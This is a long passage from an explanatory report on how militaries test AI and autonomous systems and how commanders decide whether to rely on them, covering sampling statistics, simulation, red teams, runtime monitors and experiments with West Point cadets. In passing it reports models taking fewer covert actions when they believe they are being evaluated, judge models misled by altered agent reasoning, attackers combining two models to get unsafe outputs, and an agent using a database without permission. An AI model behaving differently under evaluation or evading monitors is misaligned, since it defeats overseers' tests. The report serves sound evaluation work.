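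Testers can choose scenes systematically instead of drawing them at random. The Pentagon requires statistical methods of this sort. One kind of design puts every pair of values, such as rain with netting or dusk with long range, in at least one scene. Twenty features with five values each produce 4,750 such pairs, and fewer than 100 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. Testing every full combination would take 95 trillion scenes.

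Testing pairs of features is a good way to find faults that one or two features cause, but it can miss a fault that needs rain, netting and a low sun together. It also provides little information about failure rates, since one clean trial of a pair only gives an upper limit of 95% on that pair's failure rate. Richard and colleagues add that nobody has validated the premise that small combinations of features cause most faults in teams of agents.

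With agents, it is often unclear even which situations count as the same kind. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving units. One proposal is a routine transfer of a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another would remove the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which could lose the battle. A tester who sorts outputs by type would file both under "unit reassignment" and might check only one.

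### The next version

If the developer updates the software after it passes its 299 trials, the army has, strictly speaking, a new and untested system. Speakers who addressed the National Academies committee acknowledged that a fielded model's performance could change significantly with every update. The committee said that retraining a model makes regression testing necessary, which means rerunning earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

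Treating every update as a new system is too strict if the developer has only changed the colour of the boxes on the screen. For each change, someone has to argue which old results still apply. Regression tests help, but they are worth less than new trials because developers who have seen which images the software got wrong can correct the results for those images without fixing the underlying fault. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to keep their data separate from the training data and to renew it regularly.

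Software that keeps learning after it is deployed will change even without an update, which is why Ilachinski called for periodic retesting. The September guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which may be sensible in the forest but useless on a dirt road. Such a system can also lose skills it rarely uses, including ones it needs in an emergency. According to the guidebook, this was not yet a widespread problem in 2025.

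An agent with a memory can drift in a similar way even when its underlying model stays fixed. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When the watch changes, it passes on its own guesses along with the actual sightings, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The guesses also affect what the agent does next. Because the software version hasn't changed, no procedure requires a retest.

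Some recent models also take fewer covert actions when they believe someone is evaluating them, as Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

### What the Pentagon's guidance concedes

American guidance has moved away from relying on one large test before a system enters service. In 2023 the National Academies committee concluded that testing AI required "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. It wanted the Air Force to test throughout development and use, and to monitor systems while they ran. It also found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the changes needed, and recommended that they appoint a general or senior civilian to take charge.

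The committee also wanted more flexible purchasing so that models and updates would reach users faster. The two recommendations are in tension because each update makes some of the existing evidence obsolete, so faster updates are safe only if testing also gets faster.

Two years later, in February 2025, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* stated that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It lists reasons that include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models and their dependence on training data. Frequent configuration changes add to these problems. Together, these factors make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests to the decisions that officials have to make.

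The February guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, when they can still change a requirement that no trial could check. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that software has a stated property. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, so it doesn't rely on testing a sample of cases. But the property has to be stated precisely first. Engineers can do this for a rule like "never fly above 3,000 metres", but they can't yet use a proof to show that a system recognises missile launchers, because nobody has managed to define "looks like a missile launcher" precisely.

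The September guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world. It excludes decision aids that don't, so the officer's launcher software falls under the February guidebook. The September guidebook is blunter about the limits of testing. It says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, that test ranges lack suitable tools, and that simulations realistic enough for autonomous systems either don't exist or are at an early stage. Both documents are guidance, so programme managers don't have to follow them.

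### Simulation and tests of parts

Simulation lets testers run situations that are too dangerous, expensive or rare to test live. The Department of Defense advises them to run the system's actual software in government-owned simulators and to compare both the average and the spread of the results with those from physical trials. The department regards simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much.

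The arithmetic supports the warning. If the software completes a million runs in a simulated wood without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate there is 3 in a million. To get a limit for a real wood, the testers must add the rate at which simulation and reality disagree. If they stage 50 of the scenes live and the software succeeds in each one, as the simulator predicted, the two could still disagree in up to 5.8% of scenes. The 50 live trials would have given the same limit on the failure rate without any simulator.

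Simulated trials are therefore a poor substitute for more live ones, at least when nobody understands why the simulator should be right. Simulation is much better for finding faults. If the software keeps failing in simulated dusk, the testers know to run more live trials at dusk. They can also extrapolate further when they understand the mechanism being simulated, so a handful of flights may be enough to confirm a simulation of how a drone handles in wind. They have less reason to trust simulated leaves as a test of image recognition, because the software may be responding to some detail of real leaves that the programmers left out.

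Testing each component separately is another way to get more trials for the money. The launcher software might consist of a detector, a tracker, a program that works out map positions, a radio link and a display. Testers can run the map program thousands of times overnight. If each of the five parts works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works 95.1% of the time. For the chain to work 99% of the time, each part has to work about 99.8% of the time, and showing that takes around 1,500 trials per part without a failure.

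Testing parts separately is weak evidence because parts may not behave in the assembled system as they did on the bench. A radio may interfere with a sensor, or the tracker may receive blurrier images than anyone tested it on. For teams of agents, the assumption that parts will behave the same may fail altogether, because each agent's input is whatever another agent writes. Richard and colleagues describe three agents that plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans are based on different timetables. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict, because it arises only when the plans are combined.

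They also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker tried to get unsafe outputs from two models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment did not involve military command, but it suggests that a system isn't necessarily safe just because its parts are.

### Friendly attackers and built-in limits

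An enemy will look for weak points in the software, so an army can have its own people look first. In adversarial testing, a friendly "red team" tries to deceive or break the software. Random trials would include the netting that defeats the software on only one launcher in 100, but a red team that knows about camouflage might try it early on.

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, which engineers can then try to fix. If a red team fails for ten weeks, the army has learned only that this team could not break the system with the ideas, tools and time it had. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the attackers were not sampling at random and the enemy won't be either. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat.

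Engineers can also limit the harm from an undiscovered fault. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system during use and switches it to a safe mode if it crosses a set boundary. For example, if a drone's learned navigation software steers it out of its permitted area, the monitor can take over and bring it back. The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, even when the software it checks is too complex for that.

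The monitor reduces the number of tests needed. Without it, testers would need about 30,000 clean flights to show that a drone leaves its area on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000. If 299 clean flights show that the navigation fails at most 1% of the time, and 299 staged failures show that the monitor misses at most 1% of them, the chance of both failing is about 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but they will fail together if both rely on the same satellite signal and the enemy jams it.

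A monitor also creates new things to test. Bowers and Thomas (2023), whose work the Department of Defense summarises, studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its test flights. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews. The team traced how each command could lead to an accident, found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The aircraft's built-in protection against leaving its safe limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human may have been too. Counting clean flights would not have revealed either problem until something went wrong.

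For the launcher software, a monitor can't check whether a label is right, because it would have to recognise launchers better than the software does. It could withhold all labels in falling snow, or from outside the tested range of heights. That would remove the untested tenth of the officer's uses that raised the upper limit so much, provided the monitor can tell when it is snowing. But she would then have no help from the software on snowy days.

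### Testing after fielding

The September 2025 guidebook recommends continuing to test a system after it enters service, through performance logs, realistic exercises and further red-team attacks. One reason is that many serious failures are rare. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably not appear in 299 trials, but if a thousand units each use the software once a day, one of them will encounter the fault about every ten days.

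Use in the field tests a system in the real weather and terrain and against the real enemy, which no range can do. But checking the system's answers requires knowing the right ones, and after a strike that may be impossible. If the officer rejects a label and the vehicle drives off, nobody learns whether it was a launcher. The log will then record the right answer more often for labels she accepted than for those she rejected. A rare fault may also kill people before anyone knows it exists. Testing in the field also requires testers for as long as the system is in service, and the Pentagon has been cutting its operational test office.

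Testers can plot failures over time and project the trend forward. If a drone lost control 40 times per 1,000 runs in the spring, 20 in the summer and 10 in the autumn, a growth curve might predict 5 for the winter. The Department of Defense lists this method and its main weakness, that most such models do not account for a change in environment. The prediction could therefore be worthless for the first season of a war, even if it would be reasonable for another season on the same range.

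For agents that accumulate memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests. Testers periodically give the copy a sample of the inputs the fielded agent has received and compare how the two respond. A growing difference shows that the original test results no longer describe the fielded agent. It doesn't show which version is better, since the fielded agent may have changed because it learned something true about the enemy.

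### Claims small enough to support

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. It promised rigorous testing. To examine what could support such a promise, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. These include that repeated trials are independent, that evidence stays current until someone declares a change, and that results for components carry over to the whole system.

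In their view, the argument fails even where the claim is clear and the data are sound. A programme can run every test its procedures require and still have no good reason to think the fielded agent will behave like the tested one. So they don't think the public record supports any broad claim that an agent works.

They do think narrower claims will be possible once the methods mature. "This agent plans well" is too broad to prove. A better claim would be that an agent that only advises on allocating supply trucks in one theatre produces plans that vary by no more than a stated amount between runs, and that it cannot send an order without an officer's approval. Testers can measure the variation by running the same problem many times. Engineers can enforce the approval requirement with a rule that blocks any unapproved order. But no one can write a rule that makes the agent follow the commander's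 intent.

Testers would also have to examine how the agent reached its plan. It might produce a good allocation after consulting a database it had no permission to open, or through two errors that cancelled out. Reading thousands of records of this process is slow, so developers increasingly have another language model do it. Richard and colleagues are wary of these automated judges. They cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such judges to decide which runs a person should read, but not to certify a system.

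Where testers cannot produce evidence, the paper recommends that a named authority take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. It also recommends that the existing evidence expire under set conditions. For example, an approval might lapse when the agent gains access to a new database. These measures don't make the agent safer by themselves, but they keep people from treating a two-year-old test report as current.

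The paper's claims have not been tested either. Its conclusions about agents come mainly from reasoning about their properties, and many of the remedies are recent proposals that nobody has tried in military command. Classified programmes may already do some of what the paper describes as missing. The paper also leaves open whether an officer can supervise such an agent well enough to catch its mistakes.

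## How a commander decides whether to rely on a system with little test evidence

A commander can learn from a test report how often the software was right and how far luck could have improved its score. Whether he should use it also depends on the benefit of a right decision and the harm from a wrong one. The artillery officer's commander, for instance, must decide whether his guns may fire on vehicles that the software labels as launchers.

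Let B be the gain from firing on a real launcher and C the cost of firing on anything else. Let p be the software's accuracy, which here means the share of its launcher labels that are right in the wood where the unit will fight. Holding fire counts as zero. On average, each label the unit acts on is then worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when p > C/(B + C). If hitting the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, then B = 1 and C = 9, so p must be above 0.90.

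The threshold depends on what the officer does with the label. If the officer only sends a second drone for a closer look, a wrong label wastes a little fuel. C might then be 0.25, and labels that are right one time in five would be good enough. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, ranks military uses of AI by how much harm misplaced trust could do, with data analysis lowest, autonomous systems in the middle and decision support highest. That ranking is too coarse here because the launcher software is decision support whether its label leads to a second look or a salvo.

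### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two companies offer launcher software, and both products scored 95% in woodland. One company's testers found 19 of 20 labels right, and the other's found 190 of 200.

| | 19 right out of 20 | 190 right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 95% | 95% |
| One-sided 95% lower limit on accuracy | 78.4% | 91.7% |
| Expected accuracy, starting from a uniform prior | 90.9% | 94.6% |
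| Commander who acts on the lower limit | refuses | uses |
| Commander who acts on the expected accuracy | uses | uses |

The lower limit is the accuracy at which software would match or beat its test score only one time in 20. A cautious commander might require this limit to exceed 90%, and would then reject the software tested in 20 trials and accept the software tested in 200.

A less cautious commander might start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the trials. To find the expected accuracy after the trials, he adds one right and one wrong label to the results and takes the share that are right, which is 20/22 for the 20-trial software. That is just over the threshold, so he uses both products.

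Both commanders have read the same reports, but only the cautious one ever refuses to rely on the system. A good score in a short trial therefore doesn't lead a commander to refuse by itself. The score leaves a wide range of possible accuracies, and a commander refuses only if he decides to act as if the true accuracy is at the bottom of that range.

With no trials, the uniform prior gives an expected accuracy of 50%, and both commanders refuse to rely on the system. Nine correct labels out of nine would meet the less cautious commander's threshold, while the cautious one would need 29 out of 29.

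The commander's initial estimate of the software's accuracy also matters. If he has seen similar software get 7 labels out of 10 right in the field, he might count those as ten extra trials. He then rates the 20-trial software at 26/30, or 87%, and refuses it. He rates the 200-trial software at 94%. He is using more evidence than the test report contains, though an observer could mistake his refusal for timidity. Manson's account of how badly Maven's algorithms did away from the desert would be one reason to start with a low estimate.

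Even the less cautious commander should want more trials if he has time for them. On his own assumptions, there is a 36% chance that the 20-trial software is below 90% accurate, compared with less than 1% for the other product. If he uses the 20-trial software now, he can expect to gain 0.09 per label. If he could first find out its true accuracy, and use it only if that was at least 90%, he could expect to gain 0.29. Refusing to use the software for a month while it is tested is easy to defend if operations can wait that long.

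### Bets with unknown odds

Some caution comes from a dislike of unknown odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it. Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whether they were betting on red or on black.

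Preferring that urn whether the bet is on red or black suggests that they think the other one is less than half red and also less than half black. These can't both be true, so no single estimate of the odds explains their choices.

People who imagined drawing two red and two black balls from the unknown urn would pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than they would pay to bet on the 50–50 urn. Many preferred the known urn even if it held only 49 balls of the colour they were betting on. A commander with the same preference would rather rely on an analyst who has been right 905 times out of 1,000 than on the software, which has been tested in only 20 trials, even though the software's expected accuracy is slightly higher.

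Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. For each option, the person works out the average payoff on his best estimate of the odds (*est*) and on the worst estimate that still seems reasonable (*min*). He then chooses the option with the highest value of

ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is his confidence in the best estimate. If the lower limit in the table serves as the worst reasonable accuracy, the 20-trial software has an *est* of 0.09 and a *min* of −1.16. The result is negative, and so worse than holding fire, unless ρ is above about 0.93. The 200-trial software has 0.46 and 0.17, so it passes however little confidence he has. The two commanders in the table are the extreme cases, with ρ at 0 and at 1.

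Ellsberg imagined an objection from a follower of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms require a rational person to act as if he had a definite probability for everything. The follower objects that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious man replies that he knows how little his estimate rests on. He would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high he prefers options that don't turn out terribly if the estimate is wrong. Ellsberg wouldn't call such people irrational, and said he was one of them. Economists have argued about this behaviour since. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes it as ubiquitous and as a violation of the key axioms of rationality.

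The objection has some force for the firing decision. A commander who sets C at 9 because civilians may die, and then also insists on the lower limit, may be counting the same deaths twice.

But the limit accounts only for chance in the trials. Ellsberg's "ambiguity" also covers whether information is relevant and whether sources conflict, and he gave the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as an example. If all 200 labels came from summer woodland, the worst reasonable accuracy in winter could be far below 91.7%, and the cautious man would be right to hesitate over both products. An enemy, unlike an urn, can also change the odds after the tests. That possibility is a reason to lower the best estimate itself, so a follower of Savage could accept it without a special rule for ambiguity.

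The rule has a drawback, which Ellsberg himself pointed out. It favours whatever people already do, even at high risk, because they feel they know the odds. They may be wrong. If nobody has scored the unit's analysts on the same footage, their accuracy is unknown too, and a commander who requires a lower limit on the software's accuracy should require one on theirs.

Ellsberg's evidence also comes from imaginary bets rather than military decisions. He gathered the answers informally, and a minority of people preferred the unknown urn. Experiments are needed to test whether soldiers show similar preferences when faced with untested software.

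### Who answers for a mistake

The commander also has his own career and conscience at stake. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment, the philosopher David Danks said that modern Western militaries hold the person who deployed an autonomous weapon responsible if it fails. He thought this gave that person a strong reason not to use weapons they don't really trust.

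Blame raises C. If a wrong strike does 9 units of harm to the army, and an investigation would do the equivalent of another 10 to the commander, he will act as if C were 19. His threshold is then 95%, and even the 200-trial software, at 94.6%, falls just short. He would refuse it even if he had no dislike of unknown odds, and another thousand trials with the same score would hardly help.

A commander is seldom blamed as heavily for holding fire as for striking the wrong target. If he holds fire and the launcher shoots down an aircraft two days later, investigators may never connect the two. So he is likely to refuse to rely on the system more often than the army would want, unless his superiors also hold him to account for missed launchers.

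Still, some of those personal consequences make a commander consider harm to other people that he might otherwise take too lightly. The law also gives him reason for care. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in the journal Ethik und Militär, describes a rule from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Attacks are indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if they use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that unpredictable ones fail this test.

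According to the essay, whether a weapon is lawful depends heavily on where and how people use it. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, behave very predictably. They generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view, but they can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one into an area with civilian transmitters, the missile works as designed and the commander is at fault.

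That is a good answer for the missile, because its rule is simple enough to state in one sentence and the commander can work out where not to fire it. He can't do the same with learned software if nobody knows what it responds to. Thin evidence then gives even a commander who is comfortable with risk a legal reason to refuse to use it.

A commander's sincere trust in the software may not help him much afterwards. *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* (McFarland, 2022) observes that states discussing regulation have concentrated on whether humans can ensure particular behaviour, and have hardly discussed relying on trust.

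Armed forces can reduce a commander's personal risk by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. *The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019) proposes that trained military operators, rather than vendors, take responsibility for certifying which missions a system can do. After an accident, investigators would ask whether the unit chose the right system and used it in the right circumstances, and whether the system did something unexpected.

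*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes treating trust as an explicit contract that states what the system and its developer commit to do and the limits of that commitment. Lawyers could compare the contract with what happened. A commander who had stayed within the limits would have less to fear, so he could act on a C closer to the real harm. But the chapter concedes that a contract may not account for emergent behaviour, which is also the behaviour testers have the least evidence about.

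### Errors that spread and errors nobody can undo

Sparrow and colleagues warned that machines with the same design and training may all fail at once. Imagine that 100 units each strike one vehicle a day, relying on software known to identify targets with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, about five units a day will hit the wrong vehicle, and seldom more than ten. If every unit makes the same mistake at the same time, none will hit the wrong vehicle on 19 days out of 20, and all 100 will on the other day.

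The average is five wrong strikes a day in both cases, so the simple threshold treats them alike. The two cases are equally bad only if 100 wrong strikes in one day are exactly 20 times as bad as five. If that many in one day would also break an alliance or leave the army without shells, it is reasonable to demand more than 95%, however many trials support the figure. This gives whoever approves the software for the whole army a reason for caution that doesn't apply to an officer with one vehicle on her screen, since she faces the same odds in both cases.

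Doubt about the accuracy also applies to every unit. If the 20-trial software is really 78.4% accurate, it is that inaccurate wherever it is used, and further use won't average the problem away. Over 100 labels, the army can expect to gain 9 on the best estimate but lose 116 at the lower limit.

People tolerate unreliable equipment more readily when they know how to recover from a failure. The *Reliability Standards* essay describes a marine who keeps a rifle working in the desert by clearing out the sand. Recovery reduces the harm from an error. If a second drone checks each target and catches two-thirds of the wrong ones before anyone fires, C falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75. The cautious commander can now accept the software that has had 20 trials. Some extra flying may thus substitute for a couple of hundred trials, provided he has also tested the check.

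A fired shell can't be recalled, and Danks pointed out that a unit may be unable to recall an autonomous weapon after launch either. He was wary of fitting an off button because the enemy would try very hard to press it. He preferred to have a human decide before the mission starts whether to use the weapon, based on the system and the setting it is going into. That makes sense, but the decision then depends entirely on what the human knows at launch. If the weapon circles for hours, the setting may have changed by the time it finds a target.

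### When holding fire costs more

So far, holding fire has counted as zero. If it costs D instead, relying on the software pays when

p > (C − D)/(B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 0.90 when D is 0, 0.70 when D is 2 and 0.40 when D is 5. The cautious commander, who rejected the software tested in 20 trials because its accuracy might be as low as 78.4%, should accept it once D, the harm from holding fire, exceeds about 1.2. When D reaches 9, doing nothing is as bad as the worst mistake, so even untested software is worth trying.

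A ship's captain with a missile twenty seconds away may have nothing to lose by switching on an unproven defence system. This is the case if the crew can't stop the missile by hand and the worst the system can do is miss it. If the system might also shoot down a friendly helicopter, a mistake could be worse than doing nothing, so the captain has to consider how accurate it is.

Commanders may also rely less on a system after it fails, as they did with American Patriot batteries in Iraq. As Clark and McLemore recount, a battery running in automated mode shot down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, killing both crew members. The next day another battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that disabled the Patriot's radar. About a week and a half later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed Lieutenant Nathan White. Commanders then ordered the batteries into manual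 mode, in which a human has to give the order to fire, and the friendly-fire incidents stopped.

Clark and McLemore add that the change might not have been possible against a more dangerous enemy. There were few Iraqi attacks to stop, so a slower Patriot did little harm and D was small. It is less certain that manual mode ended the incidents, because Baghdad fell about a week after White's death and the batteries then had fewer chances to make a mistake.

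They propose making the switch routine. They call a system "restrained" when its operators deliberately slow it down so that humans can follow what it does, and "unrestrained" when it may act too fast for humans to follow. The commander of a carrier group could order the ships' close-in defences to run unrestrained in a crisis and restrained again when tension fell, accepting a higher risk of friendly fire in the meantime. On this view, the same test report can justify relying on a system during a crisis but not after tension has fallen.

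But a commander in a crisis is usually guessing at D as well as p. The warning of an attack may be false, or may come from other software that nobody has tested properly. If he doubts the weapon's accuracy but accepts the warning without question, a false alarm can make an unproven weapon look necessary.

### Whether a weapon needs more than reliability

All of this assumes that the commander only needs to know how often a system will be right. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that this isn't enough for truly autonomous weapons. They have in mind weapons that respond to changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate goal. In a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they said such weapons were probably in the near future rather than already here.

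They distinguish "thin" trust, which means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, from "thick" trust, which means understanding why it acts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because battle keeps producing situations that nobody trained for. A soldier who knows what a comrade values can guess what that comrade will do in a new situation.

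An adaptive weapon may behave in new ways even in familiar conditions, so soldiers can't have thin trust in it. Thick trust is also hard because the weapon doesn't have human beliefs and desires, so soldiers can't easily understand its reasons. Roff and Danks conclude that giving a weapon more autonomy makes soldiers trust it less, at least in the near future, and that existing methods of buying weapons and training with them provide no way to build thick trust.

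They suggest appointing specialist handlers, like those who work with military dogs, having the whole unit train with the weapon, and changing how it is developed and bought so that everyone involved understands it. British policy has moved some way in this direction. According to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive requires qualified staff, systems that operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life.

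Balis and O'Neill take the opposite view, since their definition of trust doesn't require the machine to have motives. The *Reliability Standards* essay also defends reliability as the standard, but argues that it must be judged for a particular task, place, and user. It adds that combat dogs can be highly reliable although nobody can see into their minds.

The two views are closer than they look. An engineer who knows that the vehicle in the Pentagon's guidebook brakes in response to a shade of red, rather than to stop signs themselves, can predict that it will brake for a billboard of that shade, even if no test included one. She understands why the vehicle acts as it does, which thick trust requires, without having to assume that it has values. That understanding gives her better evidence of how reliable the vehicle will be in untested conditions.

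The reliability view has more trouble accounting for restraint. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on psychological research that separates trust in performance (whether a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A drone might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but ignore the civilians beside them. One that sometimes holds fire to spare civilians would hit fewer targets but might deserve more trust. Peacekeepers and an army fighting a major war could also judge the same drone differently because they need different things from it.

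An army can test part of this by requiring the drone to hold fire in 99% of cases when a civilian is within 200 metres, and counting the failures. It is harder to test compliance with proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Competent lawyers may disagree about a particular strike, so there may be no agreed answer from which to calculate p. Roff and Danks's argument is most persuasive for weapons that would have to make such judgements alone.

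Wood expects soldiers to develop a feel for opaque machines, much as handlers do for their animals. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch a ball, but the hunting dog bolts after it while the guide dog puts its owner's safety first. A handler learns such differences by working with the animal, and may sense when it is about to misbehave without being able to explain how.

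He concedes, however, that trust from familiarity may not directly improve predictions, and that some technical knowledge is also needed. This is a large concession, because a handler who feels confident but predicts no better than a stranger is more likely to be caught unprepared. An army could check by asking handlers before each exercise what the drone will do, then comparing their accuracy with that of soldiers who have never worked with it. It would have to repeat the check after software updates, which could immediately make a handler's experience out of date.

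Danks told Increment that AI developers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but that the systems are not necessarily good at detecting when the context has changed. This suggests that reliability in stated conditions is enough for the launcher software as long as the officer can see that it has started to snow and stop using the software. Nobody can do that for a drone that searches for targets unsupervised for six hours, so its commander needs some reason to believe that the drone will detect the snow on its own.

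## Experiments on whether testing changes reliance

To learn whether testing a system makes people rely on it more, researchers have to vary what they tell people about the testing and record what those people do next. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. All were enrolled in a compulsory course, whose director had invited 529 cadets by email and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course.

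### Advice with a label on it

The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were obscured. A supposed team member then offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer.

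The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and others as "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. The survey software randomly chose the type of team member, the description, and whether the advice was right. For about one aircraft in nine, the cadet got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

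For comparison, Kahn and colleagues took 702 people from a 2022 survey that had used the same task in nine countries. They chose people aged 25 or under who had been to university. The two groups changed their answers this often:

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still under test | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

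Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labeled as tested. If each decision is treated as independent, the plausible range for this gap of 3.9 percentage points is 2 to 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to the cadets. The young civilians changed their answers more often than the cadets but paid almost no attention to the label.

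These rates are uncertain because the paper contains two sets of them. In the text, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers overall and the public 11.6%, but in the tables of descriptive statistics, the figures are 14% and 23%. Cadets changed a smaller share of their answers than the public in both sets. However, the text rates are about half the table rates, so if the table rates are right, the label's effect on cadets might be about twice as large as 3.9 points.

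The original survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), gave the task to a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. The "extensive testing" label raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 when it was a human. With a sample this size, the 1.7-point effect is statistically secure but small. People who read that an algorithm was still being tested followed it almost as often as people who read that testing was finished.

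Since the software assigned the labels at random, the label must have caused the difference, but it is harder to say why. The label mentions training as well as testing, and an analyst who is still "being trained" sounds like a beginner rather than an untested expert. The label also had about the same effect for humans and machines in the nine-country survey, so people may prefer advice from anyone who sounds qualified.

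Both experiments also described testing only with a label, without giving people a score, a number of trials or a list of conditions. The software made the advice right about half the time under both labels, so the advisers labelled "extensively" tested were no more accurate than the others. Cadets who paid attention to the label gained nothing by it, and they could not discover this because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds. A false claim of testing would presumably have affected their reliance as much as a true one.

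### Who takes notice

Kahn and colleagues suggest that education explains why the cadets responded to the label and the matched public didn't, though the researchers say they can't prove this. West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and about making decisions with it. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, compared with 0.25 for the public.

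The practice rounds suggest a simpler explanation. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the matched public sample got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the civilians had apparently not learned how to read the wings and tail, or weren't trying very hard. If they skimmed the instructions, they may well have skimmed the sentence about testing too.

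The nine-country survey supports this. People with a perfect practice score changed about 20% of their answers after advice from a tested AI and 16% after advice from one still under test. This gap is about the same as the cadets', although these people were ordinary adults. People with low practice scores changed their answers about equally often whichever label the AI had. Skill at the task may therefore be enough to make someone notice the label, even without military education.

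The samples also differ in gender, with men making up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public, and the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time doesn't matter, because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person learned little about AI in the meantime. The second reason is hard to accept for people of university age, many of whom started using chatbots in those years.

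The effect of the testing label also depended on people's attitudes to AI. Horowitz and Kahn asked respondents whether they found AI exciting, dangerous, sinister and so on, and combined the answers into a trust score. Respondents with above-average trust were substantially more likely to change their answers when the algorithm was labelled as extensively tested, but the label made little difference to those with below-average trust. If soldiers are similar, a good test report will increase reliance most among those who already like the technology, and may not win over sceptics.

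People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The averages are consistent with that reading, but the rate of changed answers alone doesn't show whether 16% or 25% was closer to the right amount of reliance.

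### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

Kahn and colleagues checked whether people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have by looking at the easier aircraft, where a careful respondent could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 cases (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the matched public sample.

These percentages seem to include cases in which the AI was right, and so understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets therefore still did better after adjusting for skill, although a practice score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of it.

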